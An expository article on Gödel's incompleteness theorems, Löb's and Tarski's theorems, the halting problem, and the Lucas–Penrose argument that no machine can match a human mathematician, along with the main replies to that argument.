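# Gödel's theorems, metamathematics and artificial general intelligence

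## What Gödel's theorems say and what they assume

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They are the best-known results of metamathematics, the mathematical study of proof. Both concern formal systems, which are precise languages with axioms, rules of inference and proofs that a computer can check. The first theorem is that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has some arithmetical statement it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

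Gödel's theorems are relevant to artificial intelligence because a program that prints arithmetical statements by fixed rules is, for Gödel's purposes, much the same as a formal system. Some philosophers have argued from this that no machine can match a human mathematician. Researchers who think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual ability, are more practically concerned with what a program can prove about itself or a successor it builds. How far either concern is justified depends on details of the theorems, especially their hypotheses, that popular accounts tend to leave out.

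### Formal systems

Metamathematics as a programme goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert. Several paradoxes had turned up in the foundations of mathematics around 1900, and Hilbert wanted to rule out any more. As Hetzl (2026) explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Hilbert built on the observation that although mathematicians talk about infinite sets and real-valued functions, every proof they write is a finite string of symbols from a finite stock. He proposed to put all of mathematics into one formal system and then to show, by elementary reasoning about finite strings, that no proof in the system ends in a contradiction.

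A proof in a formal system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. A system "proves" a sentence when such a list exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Checking a list is routine, though finding one may take a great deal of ingenuity.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Schwarz (2025), in *Logic, Computability and Incompleteness*, writes it with seven axioms, where s(x) is the number after x:

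- s(x) = s(y) → x = y
- s(x) ≠ 0
- x + 0 = x
- x + s(y) = s(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × s(y) = (x × y) + x
- A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(s(x))) → ∀x A(x)

The last line, induction, is a template that yields one axiom for each formula A. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can easily tell whether a given sentence fits the template. The other standard example is ZFC, a system of axioms for sets. It is far stronger than PA and is enough for almost all of mathematics.

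Such a system is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. It is *complete* if, for every sentence A of its language, it proves A or its negation ¬A. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a contradiction cannot be true, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods. Completeness is useful only if the system is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence and is therefore trivially complete. Hilbert expected PA to be complete and hoped for a proof that systems like ZFC are consistent.

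### The first theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. PA will do.

Gödel began by giving every formula a number. In his scheme, which Schwarz's textbook follows, each symbol gets a small code (1 for "0", 5 for "=") and the codes become the exponents of successive primes. The formula 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 5, 1, so its number is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Factoring 2,430 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method gives each proof a number. Any other coding would work, provided a machine can translate both ways. In *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, Aaronson describes the whole construction as a hack for programming before computers existed.

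Checking a proof is now a calculation on numbers, and arithmetic can express it. There is a formula Prf(x, y) that is true exactly when x is the number of a proof in T of the formula numbered y. T can correctly prove or refute each particular case of this formula, because each case is a finite calculation. Gödel used it to define the provability predicate Prov(y) as "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". Write ⌜A⌝ for the number of A. If T proves A, then T also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), since the proof of A has some number n and T can prove Prf(n, ⌜A⌝). The incompleteness theorems depend on the lack of a similar guarantee for unprovable sentences. When T does not prove A, T need not prove ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), which would require showing that none of the infinitely many numbers is the number of a proof of A.

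The next ingredient is the *diagonal lemma*. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

So D is true exactly when its own number has the property A. Schwarz introduces the trick in English first. Call the result of applying a predicate to its own quotation the "diagonalization" of that predicate; the diagonalization of "is English" is the sentence: "is English" is English. Now take the predicate "has a diagonalization that is not provable" and diagonalize it:

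"has a diagonalization that is not provable" has a diagonalization that is not provable.

The sentence is about the diagonalization of the quoted predicate. That diagonalization is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true exactly when it is not provable.

The steps are the same in arithmetic, with numbers in place of quotation marks. Let diag be the function that takes the number of a formula B(x) to the number of B(⌜B⌝). A machine can compute diag, so T can prove what its value is for each input. Given A(x), let B(x) be the formula "A holds of diag(x)", and let D be B(⌜B⌝). Then D is equivalent to "A holds of diag(⌜B⌝)". The number of D is diag(⌜B⌝), and T can prove that it is. Hence D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

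The lemma establishes only that the two sides are provably equivalent, so they have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning. Read literally, D is a long statement about whole numbers. People often say that D talks about itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* advises caution about such language.

Apply the lemma to the formula ¬Prov(x). The result is the *Gödel sentence* G, for which T proves

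G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose that T proves G. Then T also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), as it does for any sentence it proves. But by the equivalence, T also proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. In that case G is true, because G is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G. We can conclude that G is true only if we assume that T is consistent.

The proof that T does not prove ¬G either needs a stronger assumption than consistency. If T proved ¬G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G. But if T is consistent, no number does, and T can prove this for each number individually. T would then prove that such a number exists while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it is not one. Gödel called this ω-inconsistency. A consistent theory can be ω-inconsistent, so he had to assume that T is ω-consistent.

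In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is all the first theorem requires, by using a different sentence from Gödel's. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller number". Suppose T is consistent and proves R, by a proof numbered n. Then no number below n codes a proof of ¬R. T can prove this by checking those finitely many numbers, so T also proves ¬R, which contradicts its consistency. Suppose instead that T proves ¬R, by a proof numbered m. Then no number up to m codes a proof of R, so any proof of R would have a number larger than m. T can prove this too, and since m codes a proof of ¬R, T also proves R, which again contradicts its consistency.

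### The second theorem and Löb's theorem

The argument that G is unprovable used nothing exotic. It was a short piece of reasoning about finite strings, and PA can reason about finite strings through their numbers. Let Con(T) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which is the usual way to express in arithmetic that T is consistent. If PA can carry out Gödel's argument about itself, then PA proves

Con(PA) → G.

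The second theorem now follows. If PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove G, but by the first theorem it does not prove G unless it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), and the same goes for ZFC. The mathematician John von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, worked out this corollary for himself, and wrote to Gödel about it on 20 November.

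One "if" is left: that PA really can carry out the argument. Gödel only sketched this part. Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939, and in 1955 the logician Martin Löb reduced what they needed to three *derivability conditions*. Abbreviate Prov(⌜A⌝) as □A, "A is provable in T". The conditions are:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

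Condition 1 is the fact about verified proofs stated above. Condition 2 reflects the fact that joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. Condition 3 is condition 1 proved inside T. Proving it for PA takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, according to Schwarz's chapter on consistency.

Con(T) → G follows from these conditions. T proves G → ¬□G, which is equivalent to G → (□G → 0 = 1). By condition 1, T proves that this implication is provable. Applying condition 2 twice gives □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)). Condition 3 supplies □□G from □G, which leaves □G → □(0 = 1). The contrapositive is that if 0 = 1 is not provable, then G is not provable. This is Con(T) → G, because T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G.

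Schwarz points out that less is lost than it may seem when a system cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be no evidence that the system is consistent. The result did damage Hilbert's project. If ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), then no weaker system does either, and the elementary reasoning about strings on which Hilbert relied is much weaker than ZFC. A stronger system can prove the consistency of a weaker one. ZFC easily proves Con(PA), for example, since its axioms supply an infinite set that can serve as the whole numbers, but a proof in ZFC would hardly reassure someone who doubted PA.

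Löb's theorem generalises this, and it matters more than either of Gödel's for programs that reason about their own proofs. Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had raised in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own *un*provability; what about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability? Is it provable or not? There seems to be no way to tell. Löb showed that T proves it, by way of the following result:

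*If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

For the proof, assume that T proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then P", gives a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → P). Then:

1. T proves S → (□S → P). This is half of the equivalence.
2. T proves □S → (□□S → □P), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. T proves □S → □□S, by condition 3.
4. T proves □S → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
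5. T proves □S → P, from line 4 and the assumption that T proves □P → P.
6. T proves S, because line 5 is the other side of the equivalence.
7. T proves □S, from line 6 by condition 1.
8. T proves P, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof of Löb's theorem has the same structure as Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to establish that Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the paradoxical reasoning into a valid proof, but one that needs the assumption □P → P.

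The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. Aaronson goes the other way and derives Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add ¬P to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□P, meaning that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to the consistency of T together with ¬P, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By the second theorem it is inconsistent, so T proves P.

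Most people find Löb's theorem surprising because □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P") looks so harmless. The formula is an instance of a *reflection principle*, an axiom stating that whatever the system proves is true. Anyone who uses PA presumably believes every instance of this principle for PA. Yet PA proves □P → P only when it already proves P, in which case the implication adds nothing.

### Truth and the halting problem

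Arithmetic can define provability in T but not arithmetical truth. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent system T with enough arithmetic has a formula True(x) for which it proves True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. If T had such a formula, applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) would produce a sentence L, a formal version of "this sentence is false", for which T proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). T would also prove True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so it would be inconsistent. A similar argument shows that no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

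According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel found this result first, in 1930, while trying to advance Hilbert's programme. It already yields a weak form of incompleteness. Arithmetic can define the set of sentences that T proves but not the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ, and if T is sound, there are true sentences it does not prove. Gödel used a longer argument based on provability partly because many philosophers around him in Vienna regarded the notion of truth as suspect.

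A different route to incompleteness starts from the *halting problem*, which is to decide, given a program and an input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program solves it in every case. If one did, we could use it to build a program Q that takes the code of any program as input, runs forever if that program halts when run on its own code, and halts if it doesn't. Run on its own code, Q would halt exactly when it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no program can solve the halting problem. The proof is a diagonal argument, the same device Gödel used.

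Incompleteness follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem. Once we code programs as numbers, whether a program halts is a question about whole numbers. If some formal system were both sound and complete for arithmetic, we could find out whether any program halts by listing the system's proofs one after another until one established "it halts" or "it never halts". Such a proof would eventually turn up because the system is complete, and its conclusion would be true because the system is sound. This would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

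Aaronson's lecture states this argument for all consistent systems, but it also requires the system to be sound, as his blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* makes explicit. A consistent but unsound system might prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever, and the search would then return the wrong answer. Schwarz's textbook gives a proof that requires consistency but not soundness. If a consistent system T is complete, then searching for a proof of A or of ¬A decides, for every sentence A, whether T proves A. T can represent any such decision procedure by a formula B(x), so that it proves B(⌜A⌝) when A is a theorem and ¬B(⌜A⌝) when A is not. By diagonalization, there is a sentence D for which T proves D ↔ ¬B(⌜D⌝). If D is a theorem, T proves both B(⌜D⌝) and its negation. If D is not a theorem, T proves ¬B(⌜D⌝), and hence D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so T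 cannot be complete.

The computational version also helps show how ordinary an unprovable statement can look. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson by showing that no program can decide which polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients have whole-number solutions. It follows that for every sound formal system, some such equation has no whole-number solution, but the system cannot prove this.

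### A consistent system that proves something false

A theory can be consistent without being sound. If PA is consistent, as practically everyone assumes, one example is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent". Aaronson calls this a self-hating theory.

If PA is consistent, the system formed by adding ¬Con(PA) to its axioms is also consistent. If that system yielded a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA), which the second theorem rules out. Yet the system proves ¬Con(PA), which is one of its axioms and is false when PA is consistent. It also proves its own inconsistency, since any contradiction derivable from PA's axioms is still derivable after another axiom is added.

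A false claim of this sort can go undetected because checking individual numbers never contradicts it. The system proves that some number X codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. For each particular number, whether 0, 1 or 10 to the power of 500,000, it also proves that X is not that number, because this is a finite check and PA gets finite checks right. X is therefore larger than any number one names. This is called ω-inconsistency, and Gödel had to exclude it by assumption. Logicians make sense of such systems through *non-standard models*, which are structures that obey all the axioms of PA but contain, after the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, further "infinite" elements that counting never reaches. X can exist in such a structure, though not among the ordinary whole numbers.

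The system PA plus ¬Con(PA) also shows the problem with the quick argument from halting. A program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and stops when it finds one will run forever, but the system proves that it halts.

### The hypotheses, and a common misreading

Gödel's theorems apply to a system only if it meets three conditions.

A computer must be able to list the axioms. Without this condition, the theory that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom would be a trivial counterexample. That theory is sound and complete, but no program can list its axioms, so nobody can use it to check a proof. Requiring a program that recognises the axioms instead would make no difference, because any theory with a listable set of axioms also has a recognisable set with the same consequences.

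The system must contain enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, which has addition and multiplication but no induction, is enough for the first theorem. The standard proofs of the second theorem also need some induction. The theorems also apply to systems that are not about numbers, such as ZFC, if arithmetic can be translated into them. Theories without enough arithmetic can be complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the whole numbers with addition alone is complete, and Tarski proved the same of elementary Euclidean geometry and of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. The theory of the real numbers falls short, even though the whole numbers are among the reals, because no formula in its language picks out the whole numbers.

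The system must also be consistent. People take this condition for granted more often than the others, but nobody can prove the consistency of a system as strong as ZFC in a weaker system that everyone already trusts. When all three conditions hold, adding G or Con(T) to T as a new axiom does not remove the incompleteness, because the enlarged system still meets the conditions and has a Gödel sentence of its own.

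Gödel's theorems concern what a given system can prove, and they do not show that some truths can never be proved. Any sentence that one system cannot prove can be proved in another, if only by adding it as an axiom. In a less trivial example, ZFC proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this theorem.

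The popular version is partly true for ZFC. There are arithmetical truths that ZFC does not prove, and a proof of one of them would have to start from an assumption that goes beyond the methods mathematicians now accept without argument. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that nobody can consistently set out a definite list of axioms and rules, claim to perceive with mathematical certainty that all of them are correct, and also claim that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms and rules are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical truth that does not follow from them.

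## The argument that no machine can match a human mathematician

Gödel's 1951 remark concerned what someone could consistently claim about a list of axioms. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas went much further in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), arguing that Gödel's theorems refute mechanism, the view that a machine could do everything a human mind can do. If he was right, an AI might outperform people in most of mathematics, but people could always recognise some truth of arithmetic that the AI could not.

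Few logicians accept the argument, though its critics disagree about where it goes wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose revived it in 1989 and published a more ingenious version in 1994.

### Lucas's argument

By a machine, Lucas meant a device that has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules. It may contain a randomiser, but only to choose among steps that the rules allow. Its initial assumptions correspond to axioms and its operations to rules of inference. His argument then runs as follows:

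1. For any machine that produces statements of arithmetic, there is a formal system F whose theorems are exactly the statements the machine can produce.
2. If the machine is a serious candidate for a model of the human mind, F is consistent and contains ordinary arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G.
4. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
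5. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the human mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to every machine.

Lucas expected machines to surpass people in many respects, but he argued that one difference was enough to show that a mind is not a machine.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. A routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever does not help either, because the routine is itself a finite rule. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist names a machine, Lucas finds something it cannot do, and the mechanist may try again as often as he likes.

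### The missing premise

The argument fails at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*. F itself proves this conditional, Con(F) → G, so the mathematician does not yet have an advantage over the machine. To assert G outright, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and by the second theorem this knowledge cannot come from a proof in F.

We do seem to know that F is consistent when F is PA. But the F in Lucas's argument is supposed to capture everything a human mathematician can prove. As Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, it might be as complex as the brain, and there is no reason to expect that we could tell whether such a system is consistent just by examining it.

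Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. He granted that Lucas can see that, if F is consistent, G is true. But Lucas needs the claim that, if F is consistent, Lucas can see that G is true, and this does not follow from what Putnam granted.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, uses PA plus the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how hard it can be to establish consistency. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that is equivalent to a statement one can check number by number. If it is false, some number is a counterexample, PA can verify this, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged system is consistent. Knowing whether the system is consistent therefore amounts to knowing whether the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew that when Koellner was writing.

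If we assume that an idealized mathematician with unlimited time could always tell whether a system is consistent, we assume what Lucas set out to prove. For any program, PA together with "this program never halts" is consistent exactly when the program runs forever. Someone who could always tell consistent systems from inconsistent ones could therefore solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

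Lucas knew he had to address consistency. In 1961 he argued that it is reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since thinking would be impossible without assuming it. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, the text of a talk he gave in 1990, instead argues that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be ready to say whether it is consistent. If the machine is inconsistent, we need not take it seriously. If the mechanist vouches for its consistency, Lucas has his missing premise and can conclude that G is true.

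But the machine could use the same assurance. It already proves Con(F) → G, so if someone tells it that F is consistent, it can derive G in one step. Lucas would object that a machine with an extra premise is a different machine, but he needed the extra premise too. Chalmers observes that a system can learn from an outside source that it is consistent without contradiction. Gödel's theorem only rules out a proof from the system's own resources. Mechanism could also be true even if no mechanist can identify the right machine and vouch for its consistency.

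I. J. Good and Judson Webb both raised a related objection, that if Lucas has a method for defeating any machine, a machine can use it too. To make this precise, suppose that a program takes a description of any formal system and, whenever the system is consistent and contains arithmetic, prints a sentence that the system does not prove. Let S be the system that consists of PA and every sentence the program ever prints. If S were consistent, the program, given S, would print a sentence that S does not prove. But everything the program prints is an axiom of S. So S is inconsistent, which means that the program's answers contradict one another or PA. In particular, a program that prints the Gödel sentence of whatever system it receives will print falsehoods when the system is inconsistent.

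Lucas replied to Good and Webb that he was not following a fixed method. He said that a person who understands Gödel's argument can adapt it to new cases without being able to write down a rule for doing so. Perhaps people can do this, but Lucas's argument requires that they can do it without error for every consistent machine, and the incompleteness theorems give no reason to think that they can.

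### Machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing considered this kind of argument before Lucas did. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Gödel's theorem limits consistent systems, and Turing's theorem limits programs that always answer correctly. Neither theorem prevents a machine that sometimes gives wrong answers from correctly answering a question that an infallible machine cannot answer.

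Turing returned to the point in 1950. He wrote that every machine fails on some questions, but that people often give wrong answers too. He added that someone who finds a question a machine fails on has won a "petty triumph" over that one machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to beat all machines at once, since the mechanist claims that some particular machine is equivalent to the mind. That is a fair answer to Turing's second point, but it does not address his first, that people also make mistakes.

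Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that the mind might be an inconsistent machine. Lucas answered that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies." He argued that an inconsistent machine could assert any statement, whereas people withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict. He also considered machines with a rule for limiting the effects of a contradiction, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs, and dismissed them as arbitrary.

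This is plausible as a description of people, but it also suggests a kind of machine that Lucas dismissed too quickly. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed in 1957 that a machine might adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they led to contradictions. Lucas answered that we can still construct a Gödel sentence for such a machine as long as it follows definite rules, but this is not true in general.

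A machine could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, accepting each one unless it has found a contradiction between that sentence, PA and the earlier sentences it currently accepts. It keeps searching for contradictions and revises which sentences it accepts whenever it finds one. If PA is consistent, the machine reverses its decision on each sentence only finitely many times, and the set of sentences it finally accepts is consistent and complete. Gödel's theorem allows this because no program can list that final set. At any moment, the machine may accept a sentence that it will later drop.

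Lucas also complained that the machine in Rogers's proposal may settle on ¬G when G is true, and this complaint does apply here. The machine's final opinions would then be consistent but partly false, like the theorems of PA plus ¬Con(PA). Being fallible lets a machine get around the theorem but doesn't make it a good mathematician. To be good mathematicians, both machines and people need sensible grounds for choosing new axioms.

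### Whiteley's sentence

A year after Lucas's paper appeared, Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962). His best-known point uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula," as worded in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

Suppose Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If he can do so consistently, he has asserted something false. If he cannot, asserting it makes him inconsistent. So if Lucas is consistent and asserts only truths, he cannot assert the sentence, and it is therefore true. Other people can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

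The comparison is inexact, because "consistently assert" is a loose English phrase and the sentence may be odd for the same reason as "this sentence is false", whereas G is an ordinary statement about whole numbers. But it shows that an onlooker who can assert something a reasoner cannot need not be a different kind of thing from the reasoner. The onlooker may be able to assert it only because the sentence is about the reasoner.

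### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf tried to find out what Lucas's argument establishes once someone states it carefully. Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, starts from the assumption that whatever I can prove is true, and counts the logical consequences of what I can prove among my theorems. He then supposes that there is a machine W for which three things hold:

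- I can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that all of W's theorems are among mine.
- W proves everything that I can prove.

Whatever I can prove is true, so my theorems are consistent. I can prove that they are, because I have just given the argument. I can also prove that W's theorems are among mine, so I can prove that W is consistent. I know that W contains basic arithmetic, so I can express W's consistency as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). But W proves everything I can prove, so W proves Con(W), and by the second theorem W is inconsistent. All of W's theorems are also mine, so my theorems are inconsistent too, which contradicts the starting assumption.

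Lucas would conclude that no machine proves everything I can prove. Benacerraf points out that we could equally well reject one of the claims about what I can prove of W. I may be a machine whose program is too complex for me to identify. Even if I found an exact copy of myself and could inspect its program, I might be unable to show that everything it proves is true. Benacerraf concludes that if I am a machine, I cannot obey Socrates's instruction to know myself.

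In *Satan stultified*, a rejoinder to Benacerraf, Lucas accepted that no purely mathematical argument could settle the matter and that he also needed philosophical premises. In his 1990 talk he complained that a mechanist who refuses to specify the machine has made no definite claim. But "some machine proves exactly what I can prove" is a definite claim, even if nobody can say which machine it is. Mathematicians often prove that a number with some property exists without being able to name one.

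### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had seen this possibility in his 1951 lecture, the Gibbs Lecture of the American Mathematical Society. He did not claim to have shown that the mind is not a machine. He concluded that at least one of the following holds:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine.
- There are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, meaning problems that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle.

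Both may be true. The mind in question is an idealized one with unlimited time and memory, and everything it proves is true.

To prove this, suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that the idealized mind can prove. These are all true, so the corresponding formal system is sound. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true sentence that this system does not prove. The system does not prove its negation either, since the negation is false. The idealized mind can therefore neither prove nor refute the sentence.

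Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact." He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical question is absolutely undecidable, but he did not think he could prove either. Koellner asks how far Gödel was right, using a formal system called EAT. It combines PA with a standard account of truth for its sentences and an operator K, where KA means that the idealized mind can prove A. Under the rules for K, the mind knows every truth of pure logic, draws every logical consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. Koellner deliberately grants Lucas and Penrose more than they could reasonably ask for, since most truths of logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe and nobody could even read them.

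The logician William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. EAT does not prove that the mind surpasses every machine, however. Koellner brings together three results about this, two of them by Reinhardt and the last by Timothy Carlson:

- EAT refutes the claim that there is a particular machine that the idealized mind *knows* to be equivalent to itself.
- EAT is consistent with the claim that some machine is equivalent to the idealized mind.
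- EAT is even consistent with the claim that the idealized mind knows that *some* machine is equivalent to it.

These principles therefore allow me to know that I am a machine, but not which one. Benacerraf's suggestion is possible, at least on this account of knowledge and proof. Koellner thinks that EAT covers everything Lucas and the early Penrose explicitly assumed. If he is right, rescuing their argument would require a new assumption.

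The idealization also limits what the argument could mean for actual AI. A person proves only finitely many things in a lifetime, and as David Boyer noted in 1983, a machine could reproduce them all. Lucas replied that this is possible only after the person is dead, and that he was interested in what a living person *could* do. But an AI could do all the mathematics that people ever actually do without matching the infinite output of an idealized mind. Even if Gödel's theorems showed that such a mind surpasses every machine, they would not identify any mathematics that people can do in practice and AI cannot.

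### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's best-known argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), is close to Lucas's. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued more cautiously that human mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. This follows from Gödel's reasoning, but mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

Penrose tried to close this gap by arguing that we would recognise our own axioms as true and our own rules as valid. Chalmers replied that this assumes the algorithm consists of explicit axioms and rules of inference. It might instead be a neural network or a simulation of a whole brain. Some set of axioms and rules would produce the same output, but the rules could be as hard to understand as the network itself.

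The same book contains a second argument that avoids this problem. Let "I am F" mean that F proves exactly the sentences that I can prove.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Whatever I can prove is true, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an additional axiom. Given the supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it.
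4. F′ is just F with one more axiom, so F does not prove "if I am F, then G(F′)".
5. But I have just proved "if I am F, then G(F′)", in steps 1 to 3.
6. If I am F, then F proves it too, which contradicts step 4. So I am not F, whatever system F may be.

This argument does not require me to know which machine I am or to examine its program, so Benacerraf's reply does not apply. Chalmers thought this version much stronger than the earlier ones and found no obvious mistake in it. If I am F, then F can go through the same reasoning, and this is how the argument reaches a contradiction.

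### Why the assumptions lead to paradox

Penrose blames the contradiction on the supposition that I am F, but his argument also assumes that whatever I can prove is true, and that anything I have derived counts as something I can prove. These two assumptions contradict each other even if we suppose nothing about machines.

Let P(A) mean "I can prove A". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is equivalent to ¬P(D). Suppose P(D). Whatever I can prove is true, so D is true, and therefore ¬P(D). This contradicts the supposition, so ¬P(D) holds. But ¬P(D) is equivalent to D, so I have now derived D. I can prove whatever I have derived, so P(D) also holds, which contradicts ¬P(D).

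John Myhill and Richard Montague published results of this kind in the early 1960s, and Benacerraf gave a similar derivation in an appendix to his paper, where he warned that it cast doubt on his own reconstruction of Lucas's argument. These results are a serious problem for Penrose, because if his assumptions are already inconsistent, the contradiction in step 6 is no reason to reject the supposition that I am F.

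Chalmers reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He considers a reasoner whose beliefs satisfy analogues of the three derivability conditions: it believes that it believes whatever it asserts, and it knows that its beliefs are closed under simple inference and that it can reflect on them. If the reasoner is also certain of its own consistency, a contradiction follows by essentially the proof of the second incompleteness theorem. The part of that proof he uses doesn't require that a computer can list the theorems, so it also applies to a mind that no program could imitate. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot be unassailably certain that we are. One could reject one of his other conditions instead, but Penrose relies on similar ones.

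It is also doubtful that mathematicians are sound in practice. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe, whose 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted until Percy Heawood refuted it in 1890. Penrose answered that such mistakes can be corrected and are not among the things that mathematicians hold to be unassailably true. McDermott found the notion of unassailable truth too vague to support the argument. Even making it precise would not remove the paradox, because P(A) could also stand for "I can establish A unassailably".

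### Can a better theory of truth rescue the argument?

Gödel hoped for a similar argument. He told the logician Hao Wang that if the paradoxes about concepts such as proof and knowledge could be resolved, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine." Later work on Penrose's argument has tested this hope.

EAT avoids the paradox by treating "I can prove that" like "not", as something that attaches to a sentence instead of expressing a property of the sentence's number. The diagonal lemma therefore cannot produce D. But Penrose's argument has to apply truth and provability to sentences that themselves contain those notions, such as "I am F", and EAT's account of truth is too restricted for this. Shapiro points out in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that the argument's premises are inconsistent if it uses these notions without restriction. The usual restrictions either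 make the reasoning invalid or require further presuppositions.

Another approach is to use a truth predicate to state the assumption that I prove only truths, as "for every sentence x, if I can prove x, then x is true", and to adopt a theory of truth that avoids the liar paradox. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern works out what Penrose would then need to assume about truth. He must be able to infer from any sentence A that A is true. If A and "if A, then B" are both true, B must be true as well. The truth predicate must also give the right results for ordinary arithmetic.

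These assumptions are inconsistent too. Let L be equivalent to "L is not true". If L held, L would be true by the first assumption and also not true, so L does not hold. Then ¬L holds, so ¬L is true. But L is equivalent to "L is not true", so ¬L also implies that L is true. Both L and ¬L are therefore true, and since everything follows from a contradiction, so is "0 = 1", which is false in arithmetic. Stern also shows that a contradiction still follows when the assumptions are applied only to sentences that do not contain the truth predicate.

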